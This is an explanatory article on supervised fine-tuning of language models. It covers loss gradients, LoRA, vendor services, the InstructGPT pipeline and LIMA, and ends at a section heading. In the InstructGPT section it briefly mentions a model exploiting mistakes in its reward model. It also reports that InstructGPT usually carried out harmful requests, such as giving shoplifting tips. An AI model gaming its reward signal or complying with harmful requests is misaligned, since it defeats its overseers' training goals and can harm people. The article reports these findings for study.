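# Supervised fine-tuning on curated examples: instruction tuning, small datasets and overfitting

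## How supervised fine-tuning works

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adapts a language model after its main training. Developers first train a network on very large collections of text to produce a base model. They then train it further on a much smaller set of demonstrations, each of which pairs an input with the desired output. This raises the probability of the desired outputs and is usually the first step in turning a text predictor into an assistant.

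Supervised fine-tuning can use almost any number of demonstrations, and practice varies widely. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of 10 and suggests starting with 50 good ones. Pareja, Nayak and colleagues (2024) used several datasets in *Unveiling the Secret Recipe*, one of them with 308,343 samples. Researchers disagree about how many demonstrations a developer should use, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what a single training step does to a model.

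### What a base model does with a question

Given some text, a base model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A token is a word or a piece of one. To generate more text, software picks a token, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

A pretrained model given the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" may continue with "Canberra". It may also continue with "What is the capital of New Zealand?", because questions on the web often appear in quizzes. Or it may produce four multiple-choice options, or a forum reply telling the poster to do their own homework. These are all decent predictions of what follows such a line, but only "Canberra" is useful to the person asking.

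The model usually already contains the relevant information. Given the words "The capital of Australia is", it will very likely finish the sentence correctly. But it lacks a strong tendency to follow a question with an answer and then stop.

### One training step

Suppose a developer has one demonstration: the question above, with the answer "Canberra."

The software first puts the pair into a chat template, a fixed format that marks whose turn it is. A special token opens the user's turn, followed by the question and a second token that closes the turn. A third token opens the assistant's turn, followed by the answer and an end-of-turn token. When people later use the model, the serving software builds the same layout up to the opening of the assistant's turn, and the model generates text from there until the end-of-turn token appears. If a developer leaves that token out of the training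 answers, the model keeps generating text after its answer should have ended. Another common bug is using a different template in training than in use, so that every request has a format unlike any in the demonstrations.

Next the model processes the whole sequence in one pass and assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position. The software masks the input tokens, so only the response tokens count toward the score. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) do this throughout *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* and call it an assistant-only label policy. The model still uses the question to predict the answer, but it isn't trained to write questions, since those come from the user.

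The score is the loss, or negative log-likelihood:

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the input, y_t is the response's t-th token, and y_{<t} is the response tokens before it. A correct token adds nothing to the loss if the model gives it probability 1, and the penalty grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. People usually report the average loss per token to make long and short answers easier to compare.

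Last comes the change to the weights. The calculation starts from the logits, the raw scores that the final layer puts out, one for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns logits z into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

So at a position where the correct token is y, the loss is −z_y + log Σ_j e^{z_j}. Differentiating with respect to any one logit gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbf{1}[k = y]$$

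which is the predicted probability minus the target, where the target is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all the others. Backpropagation carries these numbers back through the layers and works out, for every weight, which direction would lower the loss. The optimiser then moves each weight a little that way.

### Three tokens, worked through

Suppose the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.5, the full stop 0.8 and the end-of-turn token 0.25. A low probability for the end-of-turn token is plausible because a sentence in ordinary text is usually followed by another.

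| Response token | Probability | Loss (−ln p) | Gradient on its logit (p − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.50 | 0.69 | −0.50 |
| full stop | 0.80 | 0.22 | −0.20 |
| end-of-turn token | 0.25 | 1.39 | −0.75 |

The losses add up to 2.30, the natural logarithm of 10, because the three probabilities multiply to 0.1. Sampling from this model would therefore produce exactly this answer one time in ten. Dividing the total loss by three gives a mean of 0.77, and raising e to that power gives the perplexity, about 2.15. On average, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between slightly more than two equally likely tokens. For comparison, *LoRA Without Regret* (John Schulman and colleagues, Thinking Machines, September 2025) puts the usual loss on language-model datasets at around 0.69 per token, or one bit.

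The end-of-turn token pushes hardest. Its gradient of −0.75 makes up just over half the total for the three tokens, and it is nearly four times that of the full stop, where the model was mostly right already. (This is the push at the logits. How far any given weight moves also depends on the network in between.)

Suppose the remaining probability at that last position is split between "It", which would start another sentence, at 0.45 and a line break at 0.30. The gradients for the end-of-turn token, "It" and the line break are then −0.75, +0.45 and +0.30. Subtracting them directly from the logits raises the probability of the end-of-turn token from 0.25 to 0.51 and lowers "It" to 0.28 and the line break to 0.21. A real update is far smaller, and it changes weights that the model also uses for every other text, so predictions on those texts shift too. This is why training on one question can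 improve the answer to a different one, but it can also make other answers worse.

### Epochs, batches and the learning rate

Developers usually average the gradient over a batch of demonstrations, update the weights in one step, and go on to the next batch. An epoch is one full pass through the training set. With 5,000 demonstrations and a batch size of 16, an epoch takes 313 steps.

The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the model's weights. O'Neill and his co-authors at Baseten, an AI infrastructure company, probably ran the most systematic recent tests of it. They trained nine open models from the Qwen3 and Llama families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on four customer datasets, using 5,000 examples and one epoch each time. The best rate for ordinary fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, was near 3 × 10⁻⁵. Too high a rate can ruin a run. Of 1,008 planned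 runs, 38 never reached a lower loss than the starting model, and all 38 used the highest rate tested for LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights.

Many developers also gradually lower the learning rate during training. Whether this helps seems to depend on how high the rate starts. When O'Neill and colleagues compared this approach with a constant rate on an 8-billion-parameter model, the constant rate did better at 10⁻⁴, worse at 10⁻³, and disastrously at 3 × 10⁻³. Pareja and colleagues, whose standard rate was only 2 × 10⁻⁵, found that they could hold it constant without hurting performance.

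The evidence on batch size is less clear. In the Baseten runs, smaller batches reached a lower loss, mostly because they allow more steps on the same data. In contrast, Pareja and colleagues found that for models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, batches of 3,840 or 7,680 with low learning rates beat a batch of 128 on benchmarks of knowledge and conversation. But they measured benchmark scores, whereas the Baseten team measured loss, and their dataset of 308,343 samples still gives about 80 steps per epoch at a batch size of 3,840. A set of 1,000 demonstrations would not fill a single batch of that size, so the advice to use large batches is of little use for small curated datasets.

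Developers monitor a training run with the validation loss, which is the loss on examples held out of training. OpenAI advises that the held-out examples have roughly the same variety as the training examples, and in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* the validation file is optional. Validation loss is useful for comparing runs on the same model and data, though it can mislead developers about when to stop training. It isn't suitable for comparing datasets, because response length can affect it. The four customer datasets differed about twentyfold in response tokens per example, and runs on those with more tokens ended at a higher loss per token, so O'Neill and colleagues compare improvements over the starting model instead.

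### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning changes every weight in the model. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

W is one of the model's weight matrices, say of size N × N. B is N × r and A is r × N, where r, the rank, is small. The constant α scales the addition. With N = 4,096 and r = 64, W holds 16.8 million numbers, and A and B together hold about half a million, or 3% as many. B starts as all zeros, so before the first training step the adapted model behaves exactly like the original.

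LoRA saves a modest amount of computation. For each token, full fine-tuning needs N² multiplications to run the matrix W forward, N² to pass the gradient back through it, and N² to compute the gradient for W itself. LoRA skips the last step but needs 6Nr multiplications for its small matrices, which leaves slightly more than two thirds of the work (70% in the example). The memory saving matters more. Full fine-tuning has to store a gradient and the optimiser's running averages for every weight, and Thinking Machines estimate that it usually takes about ten times as many accelerator chips as running the model. LoRA needs only slightly more chips than running the model.

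Schulman and his colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using ranks from 1 to 512 and tuning the learning rate for each condition. They used one dataset of general instructions and one of worked reasoning. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets, provided the adapter had enough capacity for the data and covered all the layers. Low-rank runs fell behind after enough training. Rank-256 adapters on the attention layers alone did worse than rank-128 adapters on the MLP, the other large block in each layer, despite having nearly the same number of trainable parameters. Large batches also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning.

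In Baseten's 72 matched comparisons, full fine-tuning always had a validation loss equal to or lower than LoRA's, but LoRA recovered a median 98% of the improvement. At the team's default settings, the gap shrank from 0.008 per token in the smallest model to 0.003 in the 32-billion-parameter one. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* says that full fine-tuning has higher quality potential. That is technically right, but the difference should rarely matter with a few thousand examples. Baseten's data was unusually clean, though, because a model drafted each answer and an evaluator graded it, sending it back for revision until it passed. Noisier data could give different results.

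LoRA needs a much higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines fitted a ratio of 9.8 to 1 across 14 models. O'Neill and colleagues got roughly 33 to 1, with a best LoRA rate of 10⁻³ at every model size up to 32 billion parameters. Part of the difference is probably an artefact. Their grid moved in steps of about a factor of three, so it could only produce ratios like 10 or 33, and the loss near the optimum is so flat that neighbouring rates score almost the same. Their runs were also short, at a few hundred steps or fewer, and Thinking Machines have preliminary evidence that the best ratio is nearer 15 for very short runs. The adapter starts slowly because changes to A have almost no effect while B is still close to zero. Someone who uses a full fine-tuning rate unchanged for LoRA will undertrain the model and may well blame the method.

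### Who still offers it as a service

Anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune an open model. For closed models, customers depend on the developer or a cloud company to run the training, and the availability of this service has become less certain.

OpenAI is shutting down its fine-tuning service in stages. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July it stopped accepting them from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create jobs until 6 January 2027. Existing tuned models keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. The company's guide lists three models for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI will retire two of them, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, on 14 January 2027, eight days after the deadline for creating jobs. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists a shutdown date of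 23 October 2026 for tuned versions of the third, GPT-4.1 nano.

Microsoft sells the same models through its Foundry platform, where customers can continue training GPT-4.1 until the base model retires. As of June 2026, that retirement was scheduled for 14 October (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft has also added open models to the platform, including Ministral-3B and Qwen3 32B, for which fine-tuning is in preview.

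Google and Amazon still offer supervised fine-tuning. As of August 2026, Google Cloud documented it for Gemini models and recommended it where the output is simple and easy to define, such as classification or sentiment analysis. In July, AWS listed it for several of Amazon's own Nova models and one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku. Claude 3 Haiku is an old model. *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced the option in November 2024, when Amazon had the only managed service for tuning any Claude model.

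### Overfitting, memorisation and forgetting

People use "overfitting" and "memorisation" loosely, and much of the argument about small datasets comes from confusing them. OpenAI's guide, for instance, describes overfitting as a model memorising the dataset instead of learning something general. It's better to separate the two, because each has its own test.

A model overfits when it keeps improving on its training examples but gets worse on new ones. Developers check for this by comparing its results on training examples with its results on held-out examples of the same kind. Whether a model has overfit depends on the measure, because its loss on new examples may get worse while people's ratings of its answers do not.

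A model has memorised a training output if it can reproduce that output token by token when given the training input. Before the update in the three-token example, a program that always takes the most probable token would write "Canberra." and then continue with "It", so the model has not memorised the answer. After the update, the program would stop after "Canberra.", so the model would have memorised the answer, which is not a failure in this case.

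Forgetting (often called "catastrophic forgetting") is the loss of abilities that the model had before fine-tuning. Detecting it requires testing the model on examples unrelated to the training data, such as arithmetic problems after fine-tuning on customer-service replies. A model can forget within the first epoch, before it has seen any example twice and while its validation loss is still falling.

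Capacity hardly limits memorisation of small datasets. Thinking Machines cite earlier work that found networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, and use the total loss over the first epoch as an upper bound on the bits needed to memorise the data. At a loss of one bit per token, a thousand demonstrations of 500 tokens each would need at most half a million bits. The smallest possible adapter on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, at rank 1, has 3 million parameters and so could in principle store about 6 million bits. Whether a model memorises a small dataset therefore depends on how long and how hard a developer trains it.

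### What the loss leaves out

The loss rewards good outputs but has no way to mark bad ones. At every position, it pushes down each alternative to the demonstrated token in proportion to that alternative's current probability, regardless of its merit. In the answer about Australia, where the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.5 at the first position, suppose it also gives 0.3 to "The", as in "The capital is Canberra", and 0.1 to "Sydney". The gradient pushes "The" down three times as hard as "Sydney", even though "The" leads to a good answer and "Sydney" is false. A developer who wants the model to learn that "Sydney" is wrong and "The" is fine needs another signal, such as people's comparisons between answers.

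The other gap is in the preceding tokens, y_{<t}, on which each prediction is conditioned. During training, the model predicts each token from the correct preceding tokens, even if it would have written different ones. When it generates an answer, it continues from its own tokens. If it has started with "Sydney", it is continuing from text that the demonstration never covered, and such errors can compound over a long answer.

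### Instruction tuning is a choice of data

The same procedure can train models for tasks other than acting as an assistant. A developer can train a summariser on contracts paired with summaries, or a classifier on support tickets paired with category labels. The training answers can also come from a model instead of people. OpenAI's guide suggests collecting good answers from a large model and training a smaller one on them, a form of distillation.

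Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations that pair an instruction or question with a suitable response. The formula, masking, optimiser and learning rates are the same as in other supervised fine-tuning, but the demonstrations are typically more varied. A run on 5,000 leasing documents teaches the model one job, while an instruction-tuning set might include a request for a poem, a question about tax and a bug in someone's code, in the hope that the model will also respond sensibly to requests that aren't in the set.

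## Instruction tuning and the InstructGPT experiment

The first instruction-tuning datasets were mostly reworded versions of existing labelled benchmarks for narrow language tasks such as translation, summarisation and sentiment classification. In 2021, two groups each rewrote dozens of these benchmarks as plain requests, trained a model on the mixture, and tested it on kinds of task that the mixture left out.

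### Public tasks rewritten as instructions

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google took 62 public datasets and wrote ten instruction templates for each. A template for a translation dataset might be "Please translate this sentence to French", followed by the sentence, with the dataset's own translation as the answer. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for instance by asking for a film review instead of asking whether a given review was positive. The team trained a base model with 137 billion parameters on the combined examples and called the result FLAN.

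They counted a task as new only if the model had not trained on any dataset of the same type. They sorted the datasets into twelve clusters by task type. For each cluster, they started again from the base model, trained it on the other clusters and tested it on the one left out. The model tested on natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) had therefore trained on no inference datasets. For that test they also removed the paraphrase datasets from training, because the two tasks are so alike.

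FLAN beat GPT-3, OpenAI's base model with 175 billion parameters, on 20 of 25 datasets in the zero-shot setting, where the prompt contains a request but no worked examples. Average scores on new tasks rose as the team added training clusters, except for sentiment analysis, which hardly helped. When Wei and colleagues trained on the same inputs and outputs without instructions, the model did much worse on new tasks. Gains were small on tasks that already look like ordinary text prediction, such as finishing a sentence, and FLAN beat its own base model on only three of seven such tasks.

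Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment at five model sizes. Instruction tuning raised scores on the held-out tasks for the two largest models, at 68 and 137 billion parameters, but lowered them for models at 8 billion and below. They suggest that learning the 40 or so training tasks may have used up a small model's whole capacity.

The other 2021 experiment, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, casts doubt on that explanation. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) trained an 11-billion-parameter model, T0, on a similar mixture and held out four task types at once. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets, and a version with only 3 billion parameters improved too. Sanh and colleagues point to two differences from FLAN. Their base model had learned partly by filling in missing pieces of text, and their prompts, which came from 36 contributors, varied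 more in length and creativity. Adding more prompts per dataset raised T0's scores on most held-out datasets but made almost no difference for FLAN. They didn't test which difference explains the results for small models.

Comparisons with GPT-3 need some caution because its scores depended heavily on prompt wording. When Sanh and colleagues tested GPT-3 with ten prompts for one inference dataset, nine gave roughly chance accuracy. The FLAN count of 20 out of 25 also uses the template that scored best on development data.

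### Where the InstructGPT data came from

The prompts OpenAI's customers wrote looked little like benchmark tasks. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 first on answers that people had written, and then on people's judgements of the model's own answers. They called the resulting models InstructGPT and built them at 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters.

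The company hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to write demonstrations, compare outputs and carry out the main evaluations. It screened candidates on how often they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and about which outputs were better, and on how well they answered delicate prompts. It also asked which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The rough cut-offs were 75% agreement and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written answers.

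Prompts were harder to come by, since customers seldom sent GPT-3 plain instructions. So the contractors began by writing three kinds themselves:

- Plain prompts, where they made up any task they liked as long as the set stayed varied.
- Few-shot prompts, where they wrote an instruction together with several example queries and responses.
- User-based prompts, which they modelled on the uses that people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's API.

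OpenAI trained a first model on demonstrations for these prompts and released it in early 2021 through its Playground, a web page for trying out models. It warned customers that it might train on their prompts, then collected what they typed there. The team removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, kept at most 200 from any one user, and filtered personal information out of the training set. It split the data by user, so the test prompts came from customers whose prompts were not used in training.

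| Dataset | Training prompts | Written by contractors | Typed by customers | What contractors supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | An answer to each prompt |
| Comparisons | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 model outputs |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Contractors wrote 89% of the prompts in the 13,000-example demonstration set, so the usual description of it as examples of what customers wanted is misleading. The set is also less varied than its size suggests, because the team turned each few-shot instruction into several training examples by changing which of its queries the model had to answer. The answers were short, averaging 38 tokens for contractors' prompts and 88 for customers' prompts, so the whole training set contains only about half a million tokens of answers.

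### The three training stages

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues trained for 16 epochs, even though the validation loss got worse after the first.

The second stage turned the rankings into a score. A contractor who ranks K outputs for a prompt gives K(K−1)/2 pairs, each with a winner and a loser, so nine outputs yield 36 pairs. The team trained a reward model, a network with 6 billion parameters that reads a prompt and an answer and puts out one number. Its loss, averaged over all the pairs for a prompt, is

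$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where r is the score, y_w the answer that the contractor preferred, y_l the other one, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If one answer scores a point higher than another, the reward model puts the chance that a contractor would prefer it at 73%. This is the signal about worse answers that demonstrations lack.

In the third stage, the language model answered customers' prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm named proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the language model towards higher scores. The whole approach is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The training maximised

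$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{RL}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{SFT}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_{RL}(x')\right]$$

Here π_RL is the model in training and π_SFT is the supervised model it started from. The term with β = 0.02 penalizes drift from π_SFT, which makes it harder for the model to exploit mistakes in the reward model. In the last term, x′ is text from GPT-3's pretraining data, and γ = 27.8 sets how strongly the training also rewards predicting it. The team generated 256,000 answers this way, about eight per prompt.

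The settings varied by stage and model size:

| Stage | Model size (parameters) | Peak learning rate | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model for comparison, 16 epochs | 1.3 and 6 billion | 9.65 × 10⁻⁶ | 32 |
| SFT model for comparison, 16 epochs | 175 billion | 5.03 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 |
| SFT starting point for RLHF, 2 epochs | 1.3 billion | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 32 |
| SFT starting point for RLHF, 2 epochs | 6 billion | 1.04 × 10⁻⁵ | 32 |
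| SFT starting point for RLHF, 2 epochs | 175 billion | 2.45 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 |
| Reward model, 1 epoch | 6 billion | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | 64 prompts |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.3 and 6 billion | Tested from 2.55 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.55 × 10⁻⁵ | 512 |
| Reinforcement learning | 175 billion | Tested at 2.55 × 10⁻⁶ and 3.74 × 10⁻⁶ | 512 |

The learning rates for supervised fine-tuning are all lower than the 3 × 10⁻⁵ that the Baseten team later found best for full fine-tuning on other models. But the largest model still had plenty of opportunity to fit the demonstrations, since 16 epochs at a batch size of 8 come to roughly 25,000 steps.

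The table includes two supervised models. The SFT model in the published comparisons was trained for 16 epochs on demonstrations alone, while RLHF started from a model trained for two epochs with 10% pretraining text mixed in. The gap between "SFT" and "InstructGPT" therefore isn't exactly the effect of adding reinforcement learning to one fixed model, although the team reports that the final results weren't very sensitive to the choice of starting point.

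Both training stages used far less compute than pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the RLHF run took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

### What the demonstrations achieved and what RLHF added

Contractors judged answers to prompts from the held-out customers. By their preferences, the 175-billion-parameter models come out in this order, from worst to best:

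1. GPT-3 given only the customer's prompt.
2. GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt in front that shows it how to follow instructions.
3. GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations.
4. InstructGPT, after the full pipeline.

The few-shot prompt was a strong baseline. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for good prompts, and the team used the one that gave GPT-3 the highest reward model score.

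The best-known figures all belong to the full pipeline, and it's a mistake to quote any of them as a result of supervised fine-tuning. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85 ± 3% of comparisons. That is demonstrations and RLHF together. They preferred it to GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt in 71 ± 4%, again after both kinds of training. The 1.3-billion-parameter model whose answers they liked better than those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 had also been through RLHF. So had the models that made up information in 21% of answers on closed-domain tasks, compared with 41% for GPT-3. (In a closed-domain task, such as summarising an article, the answer should contain only what is in the input. These two percentages pool all three model sizes.)

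The best measure of what RLHF added is the direct comparison between InstructGPT and the SFT model, which InstructGPT won 73.4 ± 2% of the time. TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, also helps separate the effects of SFT and RLHF. With the standard question-and-answer prompt, the share of true answers at the largest model size was 28% for GPT-3, 52% for the SFT model and 71% for InstructGPT. But an answer can be true and useless, like "I have no comment". The share of answers that were both true and informative was 25%, 27% and 69%, respectively. On this test, the demonstrations mostly taught the model to avoid false statements by saying little, and nearly all the improvement in true and informative answers came from RLHF.

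It's harder to tell how much the demonstrations added beyond a good prompt. InstructGPT beat the SFT model 73.4% of the time and the prompted GPT-3 71% of the time, which would suggest the two were about equally good. Yet the researchers' overall ranking puts the SFT model clearly ahead. Both results can be true because people's preferences don't have to be consistent across pairs, but the exact size of the improvement from prompting to SFT doesn't deserve much weight.

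The demonstrations also contributed in ways these percentages don't measure. Customers submitted their prompts to a model trained on the demonstrations, and supervised models wrote most of the outputs that contractors ranked, so without supervised fine-tuning there would have been little worth comparing.

### A million public examples against 13,000 demonstrations

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether they needed to collect their own data. They fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the FLAN collection and, separately, on an extended version of the T0 collection, using about a million examples of each. To give the public data a fair chance, they tried several settings for each collection and kept the version that the reward model scored highest. Both selected versions had been trained on 896,000 examples. For FLAN, the score had stopped rising after about 400,000 examples, so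 more FLAN data would probably not have helped.

The FLAN-trained and T0-trained models did better than plain GPT-3 and about as well as GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt, but worse than the SFT model. Contractors preferred the FLAN-trained model to the SFT model in 29.8% of comparisons and the T0-trained model in 26.8%. They preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN-trained model 78 ± 4% of the time and to the T0-trained model 79 ± 4% of the time, but those figures include the benefit of RLHF. The comparison with the SFT model isolates the effect of the data, and the SFT model did better with about a seventieth as many examples.

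The paper gives two reasons. First, public datasets favour tasks that a program can grade, mainly classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of customers' prompts. About 57% were open-ended generation or brainstorming, such as writing a story or listing ideas. Second, it is difficult for public datasets to cover a very wide range of inputs, at least of the kind customers care about.

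Both reasons seem right, though the comparison wasn't neutral. The contractors who wrote the demonstrations came from the same team as those who judged the results, and the test prompts came from the same source as some of the training prompts. The outcome might well have been different on a test of reading comprehension. The comparison does show that the match between training data and use can matter far more than the number of examples. It doesn't show that 13,000 demonstrations are enough, because Ouyang and colleagues didn't report how the SFT model did with more or fewer. They suggest that the broadest instruction-following model would be trained on both types of data.

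### How far the training carried over

A model could score well with the people who trained it by learning their personal tastes. To check for this, the researchers hired a second group of contractors who had produced no training data and hadn't taken the screening test. The new contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group. The researchers also split the original contractors into five groups, trained reward models on data from four, and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the preferences of the contractors they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of the left-out group with 69.6%.

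So the training did not depend much on particular individuals. But the second group came from the same two suppliers and did the same paid job. Their agreement is weak evidence of how people in other places and occupations would have judged the answers.

People had written most of the test prompts for an InstructGPT model, which arguably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The team therefore also ran the comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results changed little, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse.

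The evidence on other languages and code is much more limited. More than 96% of the data was in English and very little of it was about code, yet InstructGPT could write a short story in French on request and explain what a program did. GPT-3 responded to the French request with more writing prompts. But the researchers chose the prompts for these individual examples to illustrate the behaviour, and they did not count successes. When asked in Swedish for the same kind of story, InstructGPT wrote it mostly in English. One of the example answers about code isn't quite correct, and GPT-3 also answered that question about half the time.

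A likely explanation is that GPT-3 had already learned French and some programming from its pretraining text, and that fine-tuning made it more likely to respond to a request in any form. That would be real and useful generalisation, but it wouldn't mean the model had gained any new ability in French.

InstructGPT also picked up some unwanted habits in training. It tended to accept false premises, and when somebody asked why it's important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. It also hedged on simple questions. The researchers suspect this happened because they had instructed contractors to reward answers that admit uncertainty.

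### What got worse

Training the models to handle customers' requests lowered their scores on some public benchmarks. The researchers call this drop an alignment tax. The figures below are for the largest models, which were given a few worked examples in each prompt.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF without pretraining text | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2, questions about a passage (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
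| DROP, counting and arithmetic over a passage (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag, choosing the likeliest continuation (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Reinforcement learning caused most of the drop in scores, and the γ term reversed much of it. For every answer generated in training, the team ran eight pieces of pretraining text through the model and added those gradients to the update. This doubled the training time and made little difference to contractors' preferences. Increasing the penalty for drifting from the starting model, even to 100 times its usual strength, did not restore the scores, and it lowered the reward model's ratings of the answers.

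Supervised fine-tuning alone lowered scores on three of the four benchmarks, as the second column shows. The drop was sometimes larger when the prompt had no worked examples. On DROP without examples, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the SFT model 15.8 and InstructGPT 15.2. Part of such a drop may come from answers in an unexpected format, since the scoring compares the model's words with a reference answer.

### Whose preferences the model learned

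The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. To save money, usually only one person labelled each comparison, so where two contractors would have disagreed, the model learned from whichever one got the task. Nineteen contractors answered a survey about their backgrounds. Most of the respondents were under 35, and the largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%.

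The labelers also had to follow guidelines written by OpenAI's researchers, who settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. The prompts came from customers OpenAI had admitted from a waiting list that began with its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only to have matched the preferences of a specific group of people for a specific application.

The guidelines also changed, so contractors prioritized helpfulness to the user when producing the training data but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. The models showed the effects of the earlier guidelines. InstructGPT would usually carry out a harmful request, and one published sample gives tips for shoplifting. When told to be as biased and offensive as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

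### From InstructGPT to current pipelines

In January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that InstructGPT models had become the default on the company's API. The GPT-3 models behind these results and the exact percentages are long out of date, but the order of the training stages has lasted. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), the pipelines for the open reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 begin with supervised fine-tuning on long worked reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning, and R1's then repeats both stages. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, describes the supervised stage as establishing how the model responds and attributes the gains in mathematics and code to reinforcement learning.

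## The view that a thousand good examples are enough

The InstructGPT experiment did not show whether far fewer than 13,000 demonstrations would have worked as well. A year later, in *LIMA* ("Less Is More for Alignment"), Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a large base model on 1,000 demonstrations, without reinforcement learning. People often liked its answers at least as much as those of the best commercial assistants of the time. The experiment is still the main evidence that a small, carefully chosen set is enough.

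### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The view rests on what Zhou and colleagues call the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, the later training that turns a base model into an assistant, teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users".

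In other words, fine-tuning mainly makes the base model favour one kind of response among the many it can already produce.

On this view, if alignment is mostly a matter of learning style, a fairly small set of examples should be enough to tune a pretrained model. Teaching a model new facts would take at least one example per fact, and there are millions of facts. But a habit like answering the question and then stopping applies to every question, so a model might learn it from a few hundred examples.

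Success with a small dataset fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, since a model might also learn something new from a few examples.

### Where the 1,000 demonstrations came from

The hypothesis also shaped the dataset. Zhou and colleagues looked for varied prompts with responses in one uniform style, that of a helpful assistant.

| Source | Demonstrations | Mean prompt length (tokens) | Mean response length (tokens) |
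|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 117 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 119 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 12 | 1,811 |
| Reddit's WritingPrompts forum | 150 | 34 | 274 |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 50 | 236 | 92 |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 40 | 334 |

The researchers sampled fairly evenly across the sites of Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer network, so that the busiest topics wouldn't dominate. They took the highest-scoring questions that made sense from the title alone, and used the top answer only if it scored at least 10. They then dropped answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, were written in the first person, or referred to other answers. They removed links and images from the remaining answers but kept lists and blocks of code.

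For the examples from wikiHow, a site of how-to articles, the researchers picked a category, then an article within it, and used the title as the prompt. Popular Reddit answers are often jokes, so they chose the 150 stories and poems from that site by hand. Each of the 50 examples from Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks, came from a different text-generation task. The researchers wrote the last 200 prompts and answers themselves. Many of these answers start by acknowledging the question, because early tests suggested that this consistent format helped.

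LIMA's training set contains about 750,000 tokens. By the averages in the table, roughly 685,000 of them are in the responses, so LIMA had more answer text than InstructGPT's 12,725 demonstrations, despite having far fewer examples. WikiHow supplied only a fifth of LIMA's demonstrations but more than half of its response tokens.

Zhou and colleagues trained LLaMA 65B, Meta's base model with 65 billion parameters, for 15 epochs with a batch size of 32. The learning rate fell from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶. They found that perplexity on held-out text did not predict the quality of the answers, so they chose a saved version from between the fifth and tenth epochs by looking at its answers to 50 development prompts. That version had received only about 160 to 310 weight updates.

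### LIMA against commercial assistants

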